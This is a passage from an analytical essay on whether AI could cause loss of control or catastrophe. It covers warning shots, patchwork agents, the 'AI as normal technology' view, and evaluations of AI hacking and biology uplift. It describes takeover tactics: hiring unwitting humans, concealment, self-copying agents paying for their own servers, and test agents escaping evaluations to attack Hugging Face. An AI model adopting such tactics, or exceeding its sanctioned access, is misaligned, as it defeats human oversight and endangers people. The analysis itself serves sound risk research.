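A failed takeover can also make later attempts harder. *The bullseye framework*, a forum post by a computational physicist, calls such a failure a "warning shot". If a rogue AI killed many people before being stopped, governments would tighten security, fund more safety research and watch for the same tactics. The post adds that a rogue AI might attack too early, to act before a more powerful rival could get in its way, and so give people a warning they wouldn't otherwise have had.

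Suppose each failure cuts the reliability of every step by five percentage points, so that the second attempt has a 90% chance at each step, the third 85%, and so on. Five attempts would then have about a 47% chance of producing at least one success, with the first attempt contributing 36 points of that. The calculation assumes that people notice the failures and learn more from them than the next AI does. They might learn nothing from a failed attempt that looks like an ordinary software fault.

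Commenters on the post said that developers keep building more capable systems after each failure, which seems to me a more serious problem. They also doubted that the weak skills would stay weak. Companies want AI that can plan strategy, manage people, secure computers and run large organisations, and these are many of the skills a takeover would need. General-purpose models have often improved on most tasks at the same time. Another commenter replied that specialists would still beat any single system at its weaker skills. If the first commenters are right, loss of control could require broad ability and still arrive soon.

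### Can people or other software supply the missing skills?

An agent can use tools and hire people to do what it can't do itself. It can use AlphaFold without being good at predicting protein shapes, and it can pay a courier without having a body. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that set their own objectives and hire people only for narrow specialist jobs or physical work. A worker who handles one delivery may not know its purpose.

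This reply works well for skills that an agent can buy in small pieces. It works less well for deciding what to buy, checking that the work is sound, and keeping the helpers from sharing what they know with each other. Each extra helper might also become suspicious, which is why Vermeer counts persuasion and concealment among the essential abilities. An agent could avoid these problems if a willing accomplice did the planning, but that person would then be supplying much of the general ability. As long as the agent depended on the accomplice, the case would look more like misuse than like an AI evading everyone.

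Bengio and colleagues point out that loss of control could also begin with someone deliberately releasing a highly autonomous agent. Such an agent wouldn't need to be able to break out of a secure computer, but it would still have to survive once people began looking for it.

### Can several agents pool their skills?

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a coordinator writes the report. The group can produce a financial analysis that no single agent in it could.

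Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, provide a useful way to test the idea. In their economic model, a team's competence at work that requires both coding and writing is

*L* = 2 / (1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂),

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the team's average skills at coding and writing. The formula penalises a weak link. A coder with scores of 9 and 1 has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with scores of 1 and 9. Together they average 5 at each skill, and their competence rises to 5. But a thousand copies of the coder would still average 9 and 1, and still have a competence of 1.8. So pooling fixes a weak link only if the agents are weak at different things, which the correlated errors of today's models make less likely.

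The agents also have to work together, which has been difficult. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which groups of language-model agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and in which adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39–70% worse. Uncoordinated groups amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. Adding agents helped in *Agensh* (2026), which gave groups of agents, all running the same model, six hours on each of five demanding tasks. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 28.78% with 128. On one task, it rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128, but only to 55.06% with 1,024.

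Agents have also pooled their work without permission, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. Such pooling weakens the view, because even if catastrophe requires general ability, no single model has to have it. A company could test every agent separately, find that none is general, and miss what they can do together. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend tracking what groups of agents can achieve.

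*The bullseye framework* also expects advanced AI to consist of specialised systems under a manager, but draws the opposite conclusion, because people could simply replace a rebellious manager and keep the specialists. This assumes there will always be a manager. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might emerge without one, as agents find each other and trade skills.

### Damage short of takeover

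The weakest-link argument concerns lasting loss of control and largely doesn't apply to the other three grades of danger. An agent that fails at the ninth step of a repair may already have wiped the database at the eighth, and a criminal can make up for an AI's weak skills. Even large-scale damage that nobody directed may require an agent to complete its steps only once, before anyone can respond.

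Some of this damage could be permanent. An engineered virus would keep spreading after people had shut down the AI that helped design it, and the greenhouse gases in Vermeer's scenario would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team was interested only in extinction, so it set aside global catastrophes and the collapse of society. Anyone who also wants to prevent those outcomes can't rely on switching the system off afterwards. However, a narrow AI may not be able to cause them alone, since somebody would still have to make the virus or the gas.

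Loss of control may also be a matter of degree, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat it in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. A mild case might be an agent that copies itself between rented servers and earns just enough to pay for them. Bengio and colleagues report that agents have already earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and that some scientists fear AI systems could become something like an invasive species on the internet. They also note that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is irreversible. Like some computer viruses, an agent running on a released model could be hard to eradicate but not much of a threat. But if it lasted long enough, it could replace its model with a better one that somebody else had released, and gain the skills it had lacked.

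## The view that slow adoption and ordinary safeguards limit the risk

A third view, like the argument from ceded control, holds that the danger depends largely on what people let AI systems do. Its proponents are more hopeful because they expect people and institutions to hand over consequential work slowly and to keep checks on it.

The best-known case for this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They describe what they consider the median outcome without assigning probabilities, and they leave out military AI, which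 is a big gap in any account of danger.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a coding assistant. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption grows, and it may require new laws or changes to how firms are organised. They think AI's benefits and risks come mostly from deployment, so a sudden advance in methods need not make AI suddenly more dangerous.

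They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. A major reason is that nobody can test a complex model in every situation where it will be used. The healthcare software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that appeared accurate in the company's own tests. But one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

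Hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its fault was discovered, so it is better evidence that hospitals should adopt such tools slowly than that they do.

Learning from experience also takes longer when failure has serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because it could lose millions of games without consequences. Self-driving cars took over two decades, since each improvement depended on driving in more realistic conditions, and safety limited how fast companies could expand the trials. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that people may not want to be test subjects. Organisations can also be slow to adopt technology for reasons other than safety. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until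 their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. That seems fair. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is a reasonable starting point, but it makes their conclusion depend heavily on the evidence.

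### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a path to loss of control in which AI systems first gain power by becoming more capable, and people then lose control of them because of that power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is hard to prevent. They hope that alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend, will keep even powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power.

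Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary business practice already limits some of the risk. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned, and would not put it in charge of a factory. An AI system has to do well at unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. A system might behave well just until it gained power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look for signs of it by examining a model's internals and using other AI.

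*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* supports this view by arguing that autonomy is a design decision, so a more capable model need not be left to work alone for longer. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates to hold developers to that decision. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. If the body's own tests confirmed this, it would certify the agent for a specific set of tools and a specific environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database.

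Testers would find an agent's level by having it attempt a set of tasks alone, then allowing a little more human help each round until it reached the required score. An agent built to stop and ask for instructions should stall in the first round, however good its model is, so its rating would reflect its design as well as its ability.

Developers have a choice here, but they may not choose caution. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) say that Silicon Valley treats AI almost entirely as a project to automate human labour, though researchers could put more effort into helping people work with it. It is also becoming practical to let agents run unsupervised for long periods. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had written an operating system for $916.92. Writing in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues complained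 that the "single prompt" Google described ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google hadn't made clear what counted as human intervention. But they accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain tasks.

### The ordinary controls

The controls this view relies on are mostly familiar from other industries. For example, a company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. Under least privilege, the agent could pay approved suppliers but couldn't add new ones or read the payroll. In a staged rollout, it might spend a month drafting payments for a clerk to send, then handle small invoices itself, and only later large ones. Auditors would check its record before launch and periodically afterwards. Monitoring software would alert someone if the agent behaved oddly, and a circuit breaker would halt all payments if the day's total passed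 a limit. The company could also delay each transfer by a few hours so staff could reverse a mistake.

These safeguards don't require a person to approve every payment. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of such control because it loses most of the benefit of automation. They expect that in most cases it either becomes a formality or "is outcompeted by a less safe solution".

Other defences operate outside the agent. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a sender who is advertising shoes from one who is stealing passwords, so training it to refuse harmful requests will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and browser warnings work in both cases, and they work whether the email comes from a person, a misused model or an agent that nobody controls.

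Liability is meant to give companies a reason to adopt safeguards. A company that has to cover the loss if its payment agent empties a supplier's account will want the circuit breaker. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm, and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. They have since become firmer, writing in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026) that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear.

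Insurers could reinforce liability by charging careless companies higher premiums. But car insurers can set prices because they have records of millions of accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI risk has no comparable reference class. Insurers might build such records for small, common losses like mistaken payments, but they would have little data for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

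### Competition

Companies may stop being cautious if removing approval steps helps them beat their rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor's own remark about being "outcompeted" provides much of the support for this objection. An agent that waits for a manager's signature is slower than one that doesn't, and a company can see the savings from skipping that step every day, even though an accident may never happen.

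Their reply is that races to cut safety are old and that governments know how to stop them. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and airlines all went through one. Companies cut corners because other people bore the cost, and the race ended once regulation made the companies bear it. (Many workers and passengers died first.)

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars, where they believe safety helped cause commercial success. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faces lawsuits, and Narayanan and Kapoor draw no conclusion about it. Four companies are a small sample, however, and they operated under regulators who could revoke a licence.

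They also give an example where the market failed. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, researchers still disagree about how much harm this did, and regulators were slow to act. By contrast, when a car hits someone, people can usually see which company is responsible. Some agent failures will be similarly easy to trace, such as a deleted database with the agent's commands in the log, but others will be harder, such as customer data that leaks slowly through several companies' agents. The reply to the competition objection is much stronger for failures that are easy to trace.

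Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race between countries, because the harm from badly deployed AI would fall mainly on the country that deployed it. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But the comparison suits a hospital's diagnostic system better than an agent that can hack, because an agent on the internet can do damage in another country in seconds.

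### Attackers and careless users

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can be slow to use AI even after it becomes available, because they have to change how they work. Software can reach a billion devices overnight, whereas wiring the world for electricity took decades, but Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation hindered it.

That reply doesn't cover criminals, who don't have to go through a procurement process. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson shares their view of the job market but is much more worried about hacking and biological attacks. They say their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand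 harm and recover from it. They say it has never depended on slow adoption.

They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years. Anyone could download them, and they became core tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. Even so, for a period in the early internet, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. They also doubt that keeping the best models from the public would gain more than a few months, since freely downloadable models are not far behind.

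The institutional slowness that delays accidents with AI agents can also delay defences against them. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI agent may take just as long to replace vulnerable software. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar concession about the US government, calling its record on resilience underwhelming.

A single careless user could also harm everyone else. If each deployment of an agent had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a serious accident outside its owner's systems, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 0.1% a year with a thousand deployments and about 63% with a million. Slow adoption helps, but the number of risky deployments matters more than the average firm's caution, and a million deployments could still be a small share of the economy.

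Narayanan and Kapoor consider a case like this, in which an obscure company's agent escapes and copies itself. They class it as misalignment and rely on the same outside defences as for misuse. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough and that speculative risks should get low priority. The asteroid example seems to support the second criticism, since a 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep watching it.

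### Laboratories go first

This view is hardest to defend when AI companies use their own models. A company can use a new model internally as an agent the day training ends, without launching a product or waiting for cautious customers, so slow adoption offers no protection there.

In their September 2026 update, Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. They wrote the update in response to a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, above all the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents.

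They still think the incidents fit their framework. Known methods of control would have prevented the July attack, they say, so an extra dollar will do more good spent on control than on alignment. They don't think control is solved, and want more research, usable tools, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use the tools. They add that the public learned about the rogue agents while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This supports what they call the continuity hypothesis, roughly that dangerous behaviour will appear in mild forms before severe ones.

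Both points have weaknesses. If known methods would have stopped the attack, then a company with the expertise and every reason to use them failed to do so, which counts against the expectation that self-interest will make organisations careful. And observers can only study the agents that somebody caught, so finding clumsy ones is weak evidence about whether skilful ones exist.

Laboratories could also speed up progress itself. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the original essay claims that each round of AI progress must wait for wide deployment of the previous one. It suggests that an AI trained to be a superhuman programmer might pick up general skills that let it advance in other areas with little real-world feedback. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts a similar limit, saying that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such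 as AI automating AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

### What the view predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor give few numerical thresholds, so the signs of failure below are inferences from their arguments.

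| Subject | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Agents gain authority over costly decisions slowly, after proving themselves on lesser ones | Banks, hospitals or power grids hand over such decisions within a year or two, without a record of reliability |
| Accidents | Small, visible failures come well before serious ones, and lead to better precautions | A serious accident without milder forerunners, or an agent that evades detection for months |
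| Safeguards | Ordinary controls contain agents wherever people apply them properly | Serious harm from an agent despite well-run controls |
| Competition | Careless companies lose customers, licences or lawsuits | Companies that remove controls keep gaining ground and pay no penalty |

User counts are a poor test of the first prediction, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as much as a firm that lets an agent move its money. The hours of work agents do and the decisions they can make alone would be better measures. Accident totals are also easy to misread, since they can rise with use even as each task becomes safer.

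Kapoor and Narayanan also expect reliability to lag behind accuracy, and a paper they co-wrote with others, announced by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring the two separately. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks is as accurate as one that fails on a random tenth, but a company can plan around the first agent's failures much more easily.

The original essay also predicts that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, the other controls could also fail, because an agent could persuade staff to switch them off.

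Further incidents like July's might not settle the argument. If a company again neglects a known control, supporters can say the control would have worked, and critics can say companies don't use it. A better test is whether the big laboratories stop making basic mistakes after such a public warning.

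## How dangerous narrow skills already are in hacking and biology

People who make the argument from skill usually name hacking and biology as the abilities most likely to become dangerous first. The evidence on hacking is much better because researchers can build a fake company and let a model attack it without hurting anyone, while asking volunteers to try making a pathogen would be too dangerous.

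### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. Taking over one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, but the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

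The Last Ones was an easy target. It was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through it. Nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that security experts recommend and has no deliberately planted entry point.

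AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over this network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time, though the 12 successes don't prove that it never fails.

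The improvement since April is bigger than a rise from three in ten to twelve in twelve, because Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it never solved Zero Energy.

The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its networks before. This weakens the argument that long plans fail at their weakest step, because that argument depends on agents being bad at recovering from mistakes. In hacking, at least, the newest agents seem to recover well.

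### How much easier was the test than a real attack?

AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, no security team defended the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) fairly concludes that the result doesn't mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

The missing defenders seem to be the most important of these differences. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed by a competent security team, especially an intruder with no reason to be quiet. But many schools and small firms have no such team. The setup error is harder to judge, and AISI would need to repeat the test without it to find out how much the error helped.

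OpenAI's safeguards only help if an attacker has to use OpenAI's services, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer watching. In AISI tests covering progress up to February 2026, these models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If a seven-month gap held, open models would match GPT-6 Astra in about April 2027. AISI cautions that its figures don't show whether open models will keep up with the larger jumps that closed models have made since February. The Decoder reports that a long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

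Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a better idea of the limits, because the company also tested whether the model could find unreported flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, another sign of jagged abilities.

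AISI says its results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that the progress of the leading models changes the risk for all organisations.

### What attackers do with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software began to detect the group's malware, AI agents modified the malware until it was no longer detected. In another case, a criminal used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.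 The criminal was probably connected to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it.

In most of the hacking operations Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic says lone attackers can now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This supports the argument that AI can increase harm without being superhuman. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse. It found that high-risk attackers now stand out for "orchestration", which roughly means getting AI to run a whole operation, rather than for technical skill.

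All these cases involve deliberate misuse, in which people can take over the tasks that the model does badly. This approach worked well for a dating-app company based in China. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 people and chatted with at least 25,000 users who thought they were talking to humans. The company hired people for the live video calls, which Claude couldn't do.

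Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They may also understate what AI can do for an attacker, because none of the hacking cases involved the company's strongest models.

The NCSC has a wider view of actual harm, and its assessment changed during the autumn. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

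Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacking agents are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though later ones may be quieter. This is good evidence that ordinary safeguards work where people apply them. But an agent that searches continuously will find an organisation that forgot to cancel an old password, so those safeguards now have to work almost everywhere.

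AI agents can also cause harm without a human attacker. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during what were supposed to be security tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Hacking skill can therefore be dangerous even when nobody misuses it, although these agents didn't need much of the skill that AISI measured.

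### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The weaknesses have existed since the methods were designed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US agency NIST. They have told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are keeping secret how they found them.

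An ordinary software flaw affects people who run that software, and its maker can usually fix it with an update. But a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that relies on it, and fixing it means replacing the method in all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had a head start and plenty of engineers, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and a hospital could take much longer.

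So far, defenders have found the weaknesses first, but their lead may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could do the same, and according to the joint statement, American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research.

Finding a weakness in a cipher is also hard to describe as a narrow dangerous skill, because it is largely mathematics. AI companies have strong reasons to improve their models' mathematical ability, and almost nobody regards that ability as a weapon.

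### Flaws found and flaws exploited

By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI, as the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. But the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, and one might expect it to grow if AI were making attackers much more dangerous.

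Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's own analysis, explains where the percentage comes from:

share exploited = flaws newly known to be exploited ÷ flaws newly published in the same period

VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its list in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the flaws published, which implies a total of about 35,000. The share had been 2.7% in late 2023. Compared with the previous six months, it fell by about a quarter even though the number of exploited flaws rose by 10%, because the number published rose by 45% (1.10 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.76).

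If the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total rises to 100,000, about 1,400 would be exploited. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited vulnerabilities to its list in 2025, so this rough comparison suggests a substantial increase.

Software flaws found with AI don't appear to be unusually dangerous. Garrity identified 1,061 of them and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Across all flaws, however they were found, attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has had a "real but modest" effect.

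This is decent evidence that a shortage of known flaws wasn't holding attackers back, since they already had more than they could use. Much of the surge also comes from defenders looking for flaws to fix, so not all 100,000 vulnerabilities are new opportunities for crime.

But the 1.4% is a poor measure of how much damage attackers do, because it counts flaws rather than victims. If criminals used AI to exploit the same flaw against a thousand companies instead of ten, the figure wouldn't change. It also misses attacks that don't exploit a recorded flaw. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's report, for example, mainly used passwords and access keys that software developers had left in published apps.

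Flaws also take time to appear on VulnCheck's list. The median delay after publication fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but that still leaves little time to see what attackers do with flaws published in the autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra has been on sale for only a few weeks, with its safeguards on, so it is too early to judge its effect on losses.

### Does AI help people make pathogens?

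The most informative evidence about novices comes from trials that give some people AI and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to one of these groups and had them work in a real laboratory. Together, their tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That is about four people versus five, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference.

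The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

AI helped much more with biology done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts without AI had scores on four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The two studies are consistent if novices struggle mainly with laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive, where having read the right answer doesn't help much. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the effect could be larger today.

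Neither trial measured how much AI helps a trained biologist, though Transformer's scenario involves an expert with bad intentions. Anthropic's threat report contains some evidence on this, but no controlled comparison. One researcher, apparently with access to a suitable laboratory, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a plan for risky research on bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards blocked such work on its better models, so the researcher used weaker ones, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In another case, someone used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft, which included the central hypothesis and the experimental design, took about an hour.

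These projects could lead to medicines or vaccines, and Anthropic doesn't interpret them as signs of an imminent attack. In one 30-day period, it found about 35 research efforts linked to adversarial states, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic is worried because its automated filters can't reliably identify a scientist's purpose from technical questions. It wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

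The evidence of danger is much weaker in biology than in hacking. AI gives people useful knowledge and saves experts time, but nobody has shown that it enables someone to make a weapon they couldn't have made without it. This lack of proof isn't very reassuring, because proof might require someone to actually make such a weapon.

### Models that only do biology

Chatbots are a poor test of whether a narrow system can be dangerous, because they can also write poetry and plan holidays. Some biological models are strictly narrow. They learn from DNA or protein sequences and can work only with such sequences.

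In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), researchers used genome language models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. No human could write such a genome unaided, so the models were superhuman in this one respect. But the models could not act on their own. The researchers chose a virus that can't infect people, selected the designs and did all the laboratory work.

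A strictly narrow model is therefore mainly dangerous when someone uses it as a tool, and that person could increasingly have a general model's help too. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher used Claude to catalogue toxins from venomous animals, then developed the catalogue into a system that generates improved versions of them. The stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but the same system could produce something harmful. The project combined Claude's breadth with the specialised system's depth, much like the "patchwork" of agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

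### Can a developer remove the dangerous skill?

If dangerous skills are separate from general ability, a developer could leave them out and keep everything else. The Arc Institute tried this with Evo 2, a model of DNA, by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Evo 2 then did little better than chance at tasks involving those viruses. The protection may not last, because anyone can download the model and train it on the missing genomes.

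The same approach worked much less well for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement.

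Perhaps Moonshot's filter missed a lot of material. Training similar models with stricter filters would help settle that. A more worrying possibility is that most of hacking is work companies want a model to do. Good programmers and good hackers both have to read unfamiliar code, work out why it goes wrong and keep trying after the first idea fails. The behaviour AISI noticed on Zero Energy, forming hypotheses and repairing tools, would be just as useful in an agent fixing a slow website.

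Today's best hacking models are also excellent programmers and mathematicians, so the argument from skill needs to change. Transformer describes a hypothetical system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else, but hacking ability seems to come with a broad cluster of technical skills. That cluster still falls well short of everything people can do, so danger can come before AGI. But a company that builds a very good coding agent should expect it to be very good at hacking too, even if the company never trains it for hacking, and will have to limit the harm mainly by controlling who can use the agent and what it can reach.

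## How fast agents are being put to work and how often they go wrong

Even an agent that is very good at hacking can do little harm if a competent person checks every command before it runs. The danger therefore depends partly on how often people let agents work unchecked and how often that goes wrong. AI companies have published useful figures on how often agents work unchecked, mostly from their own products. Counts of incidents range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, largely because the people counting define "incident" differently.

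### How long agents work alone

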